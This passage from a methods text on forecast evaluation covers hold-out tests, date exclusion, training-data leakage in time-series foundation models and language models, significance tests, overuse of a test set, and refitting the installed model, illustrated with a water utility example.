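In *TRACE-C*, Faucher (2026) kept the pandemic year, 2020, as a test. The TRACE-C detector is designed to flag unusual two-hour windows in six series from Great Britain's electricity grid, including demand, wind generation and frequency. Faucher fitted it on January to April 2019, developed it on the rest of 2019, and fixed the method, the series and the settings before looking at the events of 2020. The detector then scored all 4,392 windows in 2020.

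Faucher states that the 2020 hold-out is not a normal year, because it contained major storms and a lockdown. In a year without real anomalies, every alert is a false alarm. An alarm system that raises no alerts in such a year has performed perfectly, but in 2020 the same result could equally mean that it missed every anomaly.

The detector raised no alerts in 2020, which Faucher attributes to the alert rule. The standard selection method picked no windows, so the detector used a fallback rule that raises an alert only when a window's score exceeds every earlier score. A high score in 2019 therefore makes an alert in 2020 less likely. Even if all windows had been statistically alike, the rule would have produced an average of only 0.87 alerts in 2020, so zero alerts is unsurprising and doesn't show that the year was quiet.

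The ranking of the windows was more informative. The top window was in the early hours of 20 August, which Faucher later matched to Storm Ellen. The highest-ranked window from the first two weeks of lockdown came 45th. One likely reason is that the detector compares each reading with the latest 40 readings for the same time of day and type of day. For weekdays that is eight weeks of data, so lockdown demand would gradually have become the baseline.

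Dropping 2020 as abnormal would have hidden the weakness in the alert rule. Faucher also ran four other detectors on the same data, but built that comparison after seeing TRACE-C's 2020 results, so does not count it as a second hold-out test.

### A rule for excluding dates

Anyone who excludes dates should write down the criterion before scoring any model. This prevents them from trying several cut-off dates and keeping the one that gives the best score. It helps even for 2020, although imperfectly, because everyone already knows that year was unusual. The excluded period should also be as short as the cause allows. Schorfheide and Song, for example, dropped only four months of 2020.

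The criterion for excluding a year or month should refer to causes, such as the legal dates of a lockdown or an entry in a maintenance log, and never to the model's error. Excluding the worst year lowers the average error even if nothing unusual happened. If yearly errors are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 point, dropping the worst of six years lowers the average error by about 0.25 points on average. The criterion also has to apply to periods the model forecast well, so a utility that excludes one month because a burst main distorted demand should exclude every such month.

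Finally, the report should give the results with and without the excluded dates, and list those dates and the reason for excluding them alongside. In the six-year example, the average error is 7.5% over all six years, 5.0% over the five ordinary years and 20% in the excluded year. A reader who disagrees with the exclusion can use the first figure, and one who expects such years to be more or less common can weight the other two accordingly.

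## Models pretrained on data that may overlap the test period

The tests described so far assume that the modeller controls all the data the model learns from. Users of time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai, do not have this control. The developer trains one large model on many series from many fields, and users apply it to their own series without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

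Suppose the water company downloads a pretrained model at the end of 2025 and tests it on demand from 2024 and 2025. The developer may already have trained the model on those two years of the company's demand, if the company published it, or of the town's weather and electricity use. The company can't prevent this by splitting its own record by date and supplying only earlier demand at each forecast origin, because the developer chose the training data.

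### Test sets that models have already trained on

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 published models. They first posted the paper in October 2025, and the revised version covers models published up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6%, or about 24, had not been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. A single model may not have seen many of the other datasets, but only those 24 or so could test all 22 models on unseen data. Australian electricity demand, for example, is training data for Lag-Llama and Timer but an "unseen" test set for Chronos and TimesFM.

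Comparing dataset names can miss real overlaps and suggest false ones. The same electricity data appear as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third, and one dataset in the Monash archive is part of the Australian demand data with the values divided by 1,000. Chronos's training data include solar power data from every US state at five-minute and hourly intervals, while the GIFT-Eval benchmark tests models on the Alabama data at intervals from ten minutes to a week. Two collections have a ride-sharing dataset with the same name, year and cited source, but one contains Uber rides and the other Lyft rides. *TSFMAudit* (2026) points out that exact-match searches fail once someone has rescaled or resampled a series, and *It's TIME* (2026) adds that people can't spot a copied series by eye as easily as copied text.

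Meyer and colleagues cite cases in which leakage improved test scores by over 50%. In one, Aksu and colleagues (2024) trained Moirai on a corpus that excluded their test data and compared it with an earlier version trained on some of that data. On five-minute traffic data from Seattle, the large model's average percentage error at medium horizons was 33% with the leak and 85% without it. Across the datasets that Meyer and colleagues list, the leak lowered the error by an average of 4 percentage points for the small model and 34 for the large one.

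These averages are rough. Six pairs of scores appear twice, under different datasets and horizons, which looks like a copying error. The two versions also trained on different corpora, so the leaked data may not explain the whole difference. On a taxi dataset, the version with the leak did worse at medium horizons in all three sizes.

In another case, a benchmark included three datasets that some of the models had trained on. Meyer and colleagues report that these models had 47% to 184% lower squared error than the best of the others. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that the best of the others had 47% to 184% more error, which would make the error of the models with overlap 32% to 65% lower. On datasets without the overlap, the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14%.

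### Learning a crash from another country's shares

A model can also benefit from test-period data without training on the test series. In early 2020, the German DAX and the American S&P 500 share indices crashed together. A model trained on the DAX through 2020 has learned what followed that index's values up to February. Given the S&P 500's values up to the same month, which look much the same, it can predict a similar fall by drawing on data that no forecaster had at the time.

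Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on passenger numbers in Madrid. The model forecast metro passenger numbers after training only on data from other transport, such as buses and trains. Its average error was 439 when the training series stopped before the test period and 248 when they continued through it, a reduction of 43%. The experiment was close to the most favourable case for leakage, because nearly all the training series were highly correlated with the metro series.

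Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on 484 series, including seven share indices, to test whether the effect persists in a more varied corpus. One version used share data up to December 2019 and the other up to December 2020. Neither trained on the S&P 500. Up to 1 May 2020, the average error on the S&P 500 was about 217 points for the first version and 190 for the second, which is 12% less. The second version did better in eight of ten runs with different random starting points. After 1 May, the two were equally accurate on average. The share data from the overlapping period made up less than 1% of the training values.

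This is good evidence that the effect can occur, but all ten training runs involve the same crash. The first version's share data began in 2015, so it may have done worse because its data included no comparable crash, rather than because it lacked data from this one. A control trained on data from the 2008 crash would help separate these explanations. The team also chose the second version's settings partly using share prices from late 2020.

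Meyer and colleagues argue that full-scale foundation models are probably more susceptible, because they can memorise more and their pretraining data is more likely to contain correlated series. They did not test this, and they acknowledge the size of the effect in real foundation models is largely unknown.

### A measurement on a released model

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured how much Chronos benefits when its pretraining data directly overlaps the test data. They took 299 stretches of daily rainfall from American gauges and confirmed, value by value, that Chronos's published training files contained them. They compared these with 300 stretches from other gauges in the same network that were not in the training corpus. All the stretches came from 2010 to 2014, and each had 512 days of input and 64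 days to forecast.

Chronos forecast the first group slightly worse, whereas memorising it should have made the forecasts better. Five models from other families, whose published corpora do not list these gauges, also found the first group harder, so the cause is probably the rainfall itself. After allowing for this difference in difficulty, Yang and colleagues put the largest advantage consistent with the data at about 5% to 6% in cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to what happened. The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more, so the limit is this low partly because the observed difference was in the opposite direction.

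The result is weak evidence about leakage through correlated series. Chronos had also trained on nearby gauges and on a reconstruction of the world's weather for the same days, which could have helped it equally with both groups. That benefit would cancel out in the comparison, so the low limit does not contradict the share-index experiment.

Yang and colleagues then planted copies of rainfall series in a small corpus and continued training six models on it. Exact copies gave a detectable advantage after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model. They estimate that Chronos's original training used each day of the gauge records only about once, not counting blends with other series. The small Moirai model showed no advantage even after 320 exposures. This doesn't rule out the large leak that Meyer and colleagues report for Moirai, because that leak was mostly in the large model, which Yang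 and colleagues could not train stably.

TimesFM also improved on series when its training data contained only near-copies of them (after 40 exposures) or blends of them with other series (after 20). Its developers' published training schedule implies several passes through the corpus, so a low limit for Chronos should not reassure anyone planning to use TimesFM.

### Keeping the test period out of the corpus

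Meyer and colleagues propose that every test date come after the last training date of every model in the comparison. This prevents both direct overlap and leakage through correlated series. If a developer doesn't publish the last training date, the release date is a safe substitute, provided the model's parameters have not changed since.

The main drawback of testing only on data from after a model's release is that the test may be short. If the newest model in the water company's comparison came out on 17 October 2025, only 75 days of the two-year test period remain. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring days' errors, those 75 days provide about as much information as four independent days. A developer could instead train a version of the model on a corpus that stops earlier, but that is expensive and the resulting model lacks recent data.

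*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compares 13 forecasting methods on data from 1 January 2026 onwards, after the release of all six pretrained models in the study. The table shows the lowest MASE (error relative to a simple repeating forecast) in each of two groups, the six pretrained models and four classical statistical methods.

| Series | Best pretrained model | Best classical method |
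|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.689 | 0.928 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.073 | 1.499 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.620 | 0.746 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.043 | 1.191 |
| Air quality, hourly | 0.895 | 1.024 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.155 | 1.045 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.390 | 2.405 |

Pretrained models won clearly on the first five groups. On electricity, a simple method called Theta came first, though its lead over the best pretrained models was not statistically significant. On exchange rates, no method clearly beat any other. Pretrained models therefore keep much of their advantage on unseen dates, but it depends on the type of data. The test used only one forecast origin per group, and the monthly series were scored on only eight months.

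TimesFM's largest advantage was on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of its corpus. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on each series, the TimesFM models placed 0.53 ranks better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 better elsewhere. They suggest that TimesFM benefits from having seen so many similar series, though they describe this as an association and the effect as modest. That familiarity is an advantage for someone forecasting page views, but the water company can't assume it will get the same benefit.

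Publishing the contents and dates of each corpus would let users find clean test data without waiting for new data. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for pretrained models, requires developers to report overlaps. It replaces a model's results on the affected tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an earlier pretrained model. This takes little effort, but it relies on developers to recognise renamed and resampled copies. Users also can't tell from a list of datasets without dates whether a correlated series runs into the test period.

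Private test data prevent direct overlap as long as they stay private. Forecasting competitions have long used them, and the water company can use its own records this way if it never published them. But private demand data from 2024 overlap in time with public weather and electricity data from the same year, so information can still leak through correlated series.

### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

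A live test, in which each model must submit its forecast before the outcome exists, is stricter than a test on dates after the model's release. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) illustrates the difference with forecasts of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity. Its main test uses hours after the models' release, but the team made the forecasts after the outcomes were available. For a separate log, a scheduled job issues each 96-hour forecast a few hours after its midnight origin, when most of the outcomes are still in the future.

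*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a live platform with 186 energy series from Europe and the United States, grouped into 14 daily challenges. In each round, the platform gives every model the latest 1,000 values and accepts forecasts only until the next value is due. The forecasts cover either one day at 15-minute intervals or three days at hourly intervals. The platform then compares each pair of models and updates their Elo ratings, the system used in chess. These are some of its results for 2025:

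| Model | Rounds | Elo rating | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1289 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 3,319 | 1270 | 0.682 |
| Moirai 2 (small) | 1,150 | 1263 | 0.767 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1,902 | 1240 | 0.747 |
| Seasonal naive (repeats the last cycle) | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |

On the Elo scale used in chess, Chronos-2's lead over the seasonal baseline means it would win about nine rounds in ten. The leading models are too close to rank.

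However, the team produced these forecasts retrospectively rather than live, running the models over 2025 afterwards and including each one only from its release date. Chronos-2's results therefore start in mid-October and TiRex's in late May, so their MASE values cover different months and are not directly comparable. The Elo ratings are fairer because they compare two models only in rounds that include both. But *TS-Arena* calculates the ratings' confidence intervals by replaying the same rounds in random order, which can't show how the ranking might change in another year.

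Another live benchmark, *Impermanent* (2026), uses GitHub activity, such as new stars and reported issues, and requires models to give both a central forecast and probabilities. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) also scores models on newly generated data, because frozen test sets can leak into later training.

A developer comparing twenty designs can't wait months for the result of each live test. Live tests also cover only series whose data arrive promptly. *TS-Arena* is limited to energy and does not yet supply additional inputs such as weather. Once the outcomes are public, later models can train on them, so an archive of past rounds is a clean test only for models that existed before the outcomes were published.

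### Language models asked about the past

Language models raise the same problem when researchers ask them to forecast events that have already happened. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using American inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They told OpenAI's GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before each figure. For dates up to late 2024, where its measured knowledge ended, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. For later dates, it was correct only 39% of the time, compared with about 27% by guessing. A backtest on the earlier dates would have counted memory as forecasting skill. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that telling nine models to ignore later events closed only about half of the performance gap between knowing those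 events and really not knowing them.

A developer's stated cut-off date may also be inaccurate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) got GPT-4o, which had a stated cut-off of October 2023, to give the date of a meeting that November. They caution that the model could have guessed the date from earlier news. A model's knowledge can also end before the stated date. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured gaps of up to eight months, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cut-offs within a single model.

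### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Checking whether a model does worse after its cut-off can't establish leakage on its own, because a model legitimately knows more about the period just after its training ends than about later ones. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five language models using only questions whose answers emerged after the models' cut-offs. None could have memorised an answer, but four still did significantly better on the older questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that one model's scores aren't enough to distinguish this effect from leakage, however many questions it answers.

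The comparison can also hide leakage. In the rainfall study, the period after Chronos's release was easier to forecast than 2010 to 2014, so a model that had benefited from leakage might have shown no decline in accuracy.

Zhang and Stadie's solution is to add a second model that is known to be clean. In an invented example, the pretrained model's error on the water company's data rises from 5.0% before its release to 6.2% afterwards. The company's own model, trained only on data up to 2021, goes from 6.6% to 7.0% over the same dates. The estimated benefit of leakage is then

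$$(6.2 - 5.0) - (7.0 - 6.6) = 0.8 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This assumes that, without leakage, both errors would have risen by the same amount. If the pretrained model's error would have risen less than the company's, the calculation understates the leak. With only 75 days of data after the release, chance alone could produce a 0.8-point difference, so the company should keep logging both models' forecasts before it draws a conclusion.

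## Reporting the result and training the model that will be used

Other people can judge a test score only if they know how the modeller obtained it. After reporting the score, the modeller must decide which data to train the installed model on. Some hydrologists and economists argue that holding data back for a test does more harm than good.

### What to report

For the water company, most of the necessary description fits in a short table:

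| Item | Water company's entry |
|---|---|
| Training period | Target dates from 29 January 2016 to 31 December 2021 |
| Validation period | 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2023 |
| Test period | 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2025 |
| Gaps | No forecast origins from 25 to 30 December in 2021 or 2023 |
| Excluded dates | None |
| Refitting | None during the test, and none on the validation period |
| Selection | 50 settings compared on the validation period, one model scored on the test period |
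| Baselines | Latest known daily demand, and the 2016–2021 average for the time of year |
| Data versions | Inputs as they stood at each forecast origin, scores against corrected readings |

Without the refitting entry, readers can't tell whether the score is for a frozen model or a retraining routine. If the company had started from a pretrained model, it would also list that model's version and release date.

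The errors should appear by year and by season, next to those of the baselines on the same dates. These invented figures are in percent:

| Dates scored | Model error | 95% interval | Latest-value baseline | Time-of-year baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both years | 6.6 | 5.6 to 7.6 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| 2024 | 6.2 | 4.8 to 7.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 2025 | 7.0 | 5.6 to 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Winters | 5.8 | 3.6 to 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
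| Springs | 6.2 | 4.0 to 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Summers | 8.2 | 6.0 to 10.4 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Autumns | 6.2 | 4.0 to 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.4 |

The overall error is within the 7% limit for the pumps, but the summer error is not. The intervals allow for a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring days' errors. If the company treated the 184 summer days as independent, the summer interval would run from 7.8% to 8.6%, and the model would seem certain to exceed the limit in summer. The interval that allows for correlation is wider and includes 7%, so the two summers of data give reason for concern but are too few to confirm that the model exceeds the limit in summer.

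### Whether the model beats the baseline

Economists usually compare two forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test. It starts from the daily difference $d_t$ between the two errors and divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of days and $\hat\omega$ is the estimated variance of the daily differences after allowing for autocorrelation. A value above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the model beats the latest-value baseline by 1.6 points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring days. Then $\hat\omega$ is 64, the standard error is 0.3 points, and the test statistic is 5.4. The model is clearly better than this baseline, even though the company can't tell whether its average error meets the 7% limit.

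A non-significant result is harder to interpret. Coroneo and Iacone (2021), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the test is less likely to detect a real difference as the autocorrelation in $d_t$ grows. They note that this autocorrelation can come simply from comparing a good forecast with a naive one, or from a short test period.

The estimate $\hat\omega$ can also fail. For a forecast several days ahead, a common method adds the estimated covariances between nearby days to the variance, and with little data these covariances can be negative enough to make the total negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens often at sample sizes researchers use in practice. Some estimators guarantee a positive value, so the company should use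 one of them and name it in the report.

### How a test period wears out

If a modeller scores many models on the test period and reports the best, part of that model's lead is luck. Li's limit for tuning, about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors, applies here too. The water company's two-year test has a standard error of 0.48 points, which gives these figures:

| Models tried | Upper limit (standard errors) | Upper limit (points) | Average if the scores are independent (standard errors) |
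|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Comparing ten models on the test set inflates the best score by more than half as much as comparing a thousand would, so a modeller who has looked at the test scores "only a few times" is less protected than it might seem.

Suppose 50 models all have a true error of 7.5%. If their scores were independent, the best score would average about 6.4% and appear to meet the company's limit. If the correlation between any two scores is $r$, the average gap between the best score and the true error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. At $r = 0.8$, the gap falls to about one standard error, and the best score averages about 7.0%.

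This can happen without anyone cheating. Inoue and Kilian (2002; journal version 2005) point out in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* that a researcher who has seen the out-of-sample results can try other predictors before publishing. Readers see the same inflation if several researchers each try one predictor on the same data and journals publish only the significant results. Inoue and Kilian conclude that an out-of-sample test offers no more protection against this kind of search than an ordinary test on the full sample.

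### Searching over the split date

A modeller can get the same false success from a single model by trying several split dates. In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, Hansen and Timmermann (2012) calculated the size of this effect for a test common in economics. The test compares a simple linear model with one that has extra predictors, refits both before every forecast, and checks whether the larger model has a smaller squared error after the split.

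Let $s$ be the share of the record before the split. The test statistic is the total reduction in squared error after the split, divided by the error variance. If there is one extra predictor and it is useless, then in a long record with constant error variance the statistic behaves like

$$\sqrt{1-s}\,\bigl(Z_1^2 - Z_2^2\bigr) + \ln s,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average is $\ln s$, which is negative because estimating a useless parameter makes forecasts slightly worse. For any single split date chosen in advance, a modeller can read off a threshold that a useless predictor exceeds only 5% of the time.

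When a modeller tries every split between 10% and 90% of the record and keeps the most favourable, a useless predictor passes the 5% test 15% of the time. With five useless predictors it is nearly 22%. The rates are not higher still because neighbouring split dates share most of their test data. To keep the true rate at 5% with one extra predictor, Hansen and Timmermann require the smallest p-value across all the splits to fall below 1.3%. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if the predictor is useless.)

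Late splits are the most prone to false findings. Searching for a split point only between 80% and 90% of the record is enough to raise the rate of false findings above 10%. Early splits, which leave a long test period, are also better at detecting a predictor that works. The part of the statistic that reflects a real effect grows with $\sqrt{1-s}$, where $s$ is the fraction of the record before the split, so it is three times as large for a split at 10% as for one at 90%. Splitting early suits models that a forecaster refits at every step, because a frozen model would have very little training data.

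Hansen and Timmermann applied the correction to monthly American share returns from 1926 to 2010. The default spread, which is the difference in yield between lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds, seemed to predict returns only if the test period began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which is not significant even at the 10% level after the correction. The dividend yield, with a smallest p-value below 0.1%, remained significant. In a third example, adding four summary measures of the economy to an inflation forecast looked worthwhile for many test periods that began after 1979, but that result was not significant after the correction either.

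### A final period scored once

The usual remedy is to hold out a final period and not use it to make any choices. The modeller should choose the split date for a reason that does not depend on the scores, such as the start of a year or the date a new meter came into use. If the modeller tried several split dates, the report should show the results for all of them.

If the water company improves its model after a failure on the 2024 and 2025 data, it can wait for the 2026 data and test the new version on that. A time series keeps gaining new test data, unlike a fixed collection of photographs, but a single new year gives only an imprecise score.

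Li also mentions a way to reuse a hold-out that Dwork and colleagues developed in 2015. Software adds a little random noise to each score before the modeller sees it, so that the score depends very little on any one observation. The inflation then depends on how much information the modeller has extracted rather than on the number of models. The original guarantee assumes independent observations, so it does not carry over directly to autocorrelated data.

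### The case for training on everything

In *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*, Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018) argue that for many river models, holding years back from calibration does too much harm, and that modellers should skip validation.

They used two models, with 6 and 21 parameters, on three North American rivers. From each 25-year record they set aside one year to start the simulation and eight randomly chosen years for the final test. They calibrated the models on between one and all 16 of the remaining years, with up to 100 random selections for each number of years. They repeated the procedure with 30 different sets of test years, which took almost 240,000 calibrations.

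Models calibrated on more years scored higher on the test years, and calibrating on all 16 years was the most robust choice. Adding the last year or so often raised the score very little. Arsenault and colleagues concede that a difference of 0.001 in their score, on which a perfect model gets 1, may not matter in practice.

They also found that some years are hard to simulate even with good parameters. The parameters calibrated on all 16 years did well on the test years but scored badly in a few individual years. A hydrologist who calibrated on 15 years and validated on one of those years might see a much lower validation score and reject a good model. This is a strong argument against one-year validation periods, though reporting a proper interval for that year's score would make the mistake less likely.

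The test years in this study came from the same period as the calibration years, and the team chose rivers whose flow had no significant trend. The results therefore show that more data help, but not how well a model performs in a later period. Shen and colleagues, who compared 50 splitting schemes, did test on later years. As Bierkens describes the design, they imagined a modeller building a model in a given year, such as 1990, with ten years of data to divide between calibration and validation, and then scored the model on years after that. The advantage of calibrating on the full record did not depend on the build year.

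Shen's doctoral thesis, *Rethinking the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, extended the comparison to 44 methods, covering both continuous and scattered calibration years, with over 400,000 rounds of calibration and validation and 1.7 million tests. Shen gave the same advice and added that hydrologists who do run a validation experiment should then rebuild the model on all the data before using it.

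### The case for testing on everything

Some economists object to the split for a different reason. They often want to know whether one variable helps to predict another at all, and a full-sample test uses more data to answer that question. Inoue and Kilian compared the two approaches in simulations with one candidate predictor, using 30% to 70% of the record for the first stage. The full-sample tests detected the relationship more often at every share and for every strength of relationship they tried. They argue that when out-of-sample tests fail to confirm a full-sample result, the split may have left too little data to detect a real effect.

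With two candidate predictors and thresholds corrected for the search, a full-sample test for an effect in a known direction still did best. But a full-sample test for an effect in either direction sometimes did worse than an out-of-sample test that refits at every step.

Diebold concludes from Hansen and Timmermann's mathematics that, in the settings they consider, comparing models with an out-of-sample test loses power and brings no benefit, because the test's power comes only from the data after the split. Diebold also stresses that the Diebold–Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models.

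These arguments apply less well to the water company. Inoue and Kilian's corrected thresholds rely on linear models, because someone could build an unlimited number of non-linear models from the same predictors. Nobody can look up the right threshold for a neural network that may have memorised its training data. Inoue and Kilian also treat their question as separate from choosing a forecasting model, since a model that leaves out a real but weak effect can forecast better than one that has to estimate it.

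The difference grows when relationships change over time. Full-sample tests can detect a relationship that held for only part of the record, which Inoue and Kilian count as a strength. That helps an economist who asks whether the relationship ever existed, but a relationship that ended in 2019 would mislead a company that needs forecasts for next year.

### Which model to install, and whether it works

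The hydrologists' results concern which parameters to use in the final model. We still need to find out whether that model will be good enough. Both teams relied on held-back years to reach their conclusions, and without them Arsenault and colleagues could not have shown that 16 years of calibration worked better than 15.

Whether validation can safely be skipped also depends on the size of the model. Sixteen years of daily flows provide more than 5,800 observations for at most 21 parameters, so these models have little capacity to memorise particular dates. Shen and colleagues used the same two model families, GR4J and HMETS. A neural network can have far more parameters than observations, and its developer usually needs validation data to decide when to stop training. Skipping validation for such a model would remove the main safeguard against memorisation.

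More varied training data also do not guarantee that a model will cope with varied conditions, so adding a drought to the training data may not fix a model that failed a drought test. Trotter, Saft and colleagues (2021), in *"Naïve" inclusion of diverse climates in calibration is not sufficient to improve model reliability*, tested this with five river models in 155 catchments in the Australian state of Victoria. They calibrated each model on the years before the drought of 1997 to 2009, then on the same years plus the drought, and scored both versions on the drought.

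The second version had already been trained on the test data, which should have been a large advantage. But its average score rose by only 0.012, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the improvement wasn't significant for any of the five models. This gain closed about 2% of the gap to a version calibrated on the drought alone. Trotter and colleagues suggest that the calibration gave the dry years too little weight, or that the models' equations can't represent both regimes. The way many of these rivers respond to rain had also changed. So the water company can add the hot summer of 2022 to its training data after a failed stress test, but it shouldn't assume that the new model would pass.

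### How old the training data are

Validating on the newest data leaves less data for training, and that data is older. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, tried to isolate the effect of age. They used tabular data in which each row is a separate, dated case, such as an insurance quote or a food delivery. They always tested on data that came after all the training and validation data, and varied only how they divided the earlier data.

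Three types of neural network took part in these comparisons:

| Change to the split | Average change in performance |
|---|---|
| Train on data right up to the test period, with the same validation data | +1.62% |
| Validate on dates about as far from the training data as the test dates are | +0.59% |
| Validate on the earliest data instead, with the training data still recent | −0.91% |

Removing the lag between training and use helped most. ModernNCA, which predicts from the most similar training examples, gained 2.19%, presumably because recent examples are more like the test cases. The choice of validation dates mattered more for TabM, which averages several networks and gained 0.83%.

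Removing the lag improved results more than moving the validation data to the start of the record worsened them. Cai and Ye therefore recommend reversing the usual order, training the model on the latest data and validating it on the earliest. They reason that the difference between two periods depends mainly on how far apart they are, regardless of which comes first. They found this roughly true of their datasets, though less so where the data were spread unevenly over time.

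Across 11 methods, this reversed split improved performance by an average of 2.18% over the usual split, and a random split improved it by 2.17%. But the random split raised the standard deviation of the scores by 154% on average, compared with 17% for the reversed split. Most of that 154% comes from two tree-based methods, XGBoost and LightGBM. For several neural networks, the random split was no less stable than the usual one.

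These results are about choosing a model, and the validation scores behind them do not estimate future error. Cai and Ye could compare the splits only because they had a later test period. The advice may not suit the water company, because its rows are consecutive days of one series and a random validation set would leak. On the icebreaker, moreover, settings chosen on forward tests gave the better model. The company could compare the usual and reversed orders on 2016 to 2023 and leave 2024 and 2025 untouched.

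### Putting the same kinds of event in both sets

Maier, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *On how data are partitioned in model development and evaluation*, object to the chronological split because it leaves too much to chance. If a river's early years were mostly dry and its later years mostly wet, a model trained on the first 60% has hardly any floods to learn from, and its poor score on the rest is little evidence of how good it could have been. They compare this to teaching a class about groundwater and then testing it on rivers. They want both the training data and the test data to include every kind of event in the record.

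It is hard to dispute that the model the company finally installs should be trained on every kind of event. But if every kind of event in the test data also appears in the training data, the test can't measure how well the model performs in conditions it wasn't trained on. A planner who expects a drier future needs that information, and Klemeš's differential test is designed to provide it.

Maier and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to handle conditions that the record covers well from its ability to extrapolate, and their recommendations mainly concern the former. They also argue that there is little reason to trust a model in new conditions if it fails in familiar ones. That is a good reason to run both kinds of test, but a balanced split can't replace a stress test.

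Sorting events into two balanced sets usually breaks date order, which can bring back leakage. A modeller can instead answer much of the objection by keeping a chronological split and reporting the number of events on each side. If the water company's training period has six hot spells and its test period has none, readers will know that the score doesn't measure how the model performs in hot weather.

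### Refitting before use

Testing the model first and refitting it afterwards serves both aims. Trotter and colleagues describe this as standard practice for river models that have to work in a changing climate. The water company would test the model it trained on 2016 to 2021, then train a new one with the same settings on all the data up to the end of 2025. The new model is trained on four more years of data, which end just before the company starts to use it.

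But the new model has no test score. The 6.6% was measured on the earlier model, and scoring the new one on 2024 and 2025 would only show how well it fits data it was trained on. The report should therefore give the dates for both models and state which one the score refers to.

To keep the final model as comparable as possible to the tested one, the company should carry over the features, settings and preprocessing steps, and recalculate only what it estimates from data, such as the averages used for scaling. If the model is a neural network, the company has no validation data left to decide when to stop training, but it can reuse the number of passes through the data that worked best before, as the groundwater team did with its training length. If it wants to change anything else, it needs another test.

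Past refits are the best available evidence that the new one will work. If the company ran a rolling-origin evaluation from 2022 to 2025, it knows whether each yearly refit beat the older model in the following year. It is encouraging if all four did, though four is a small sample. If the gains were close to zero, the company has less reason to replace a tested model with an untested one.

Before the switch, the company can run both models on the same recent inputs and look at the days when their forecasts differ most. A large difference may come from a real change in demand that only the new model has learned, or from a drifting flow meter.

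After the switch, the company should keep the old model running in the background and log both models' forecasts. This will be the new model's first real test, and comparing the two on the same days removes much of the noise from easy and hard weeks. Even so, if the daily difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring days, the company needs about 400 days to confirm an average difference of 0.3 points. A serious fault would show much sooner, and with the old model still running, the company could switch back the same day.
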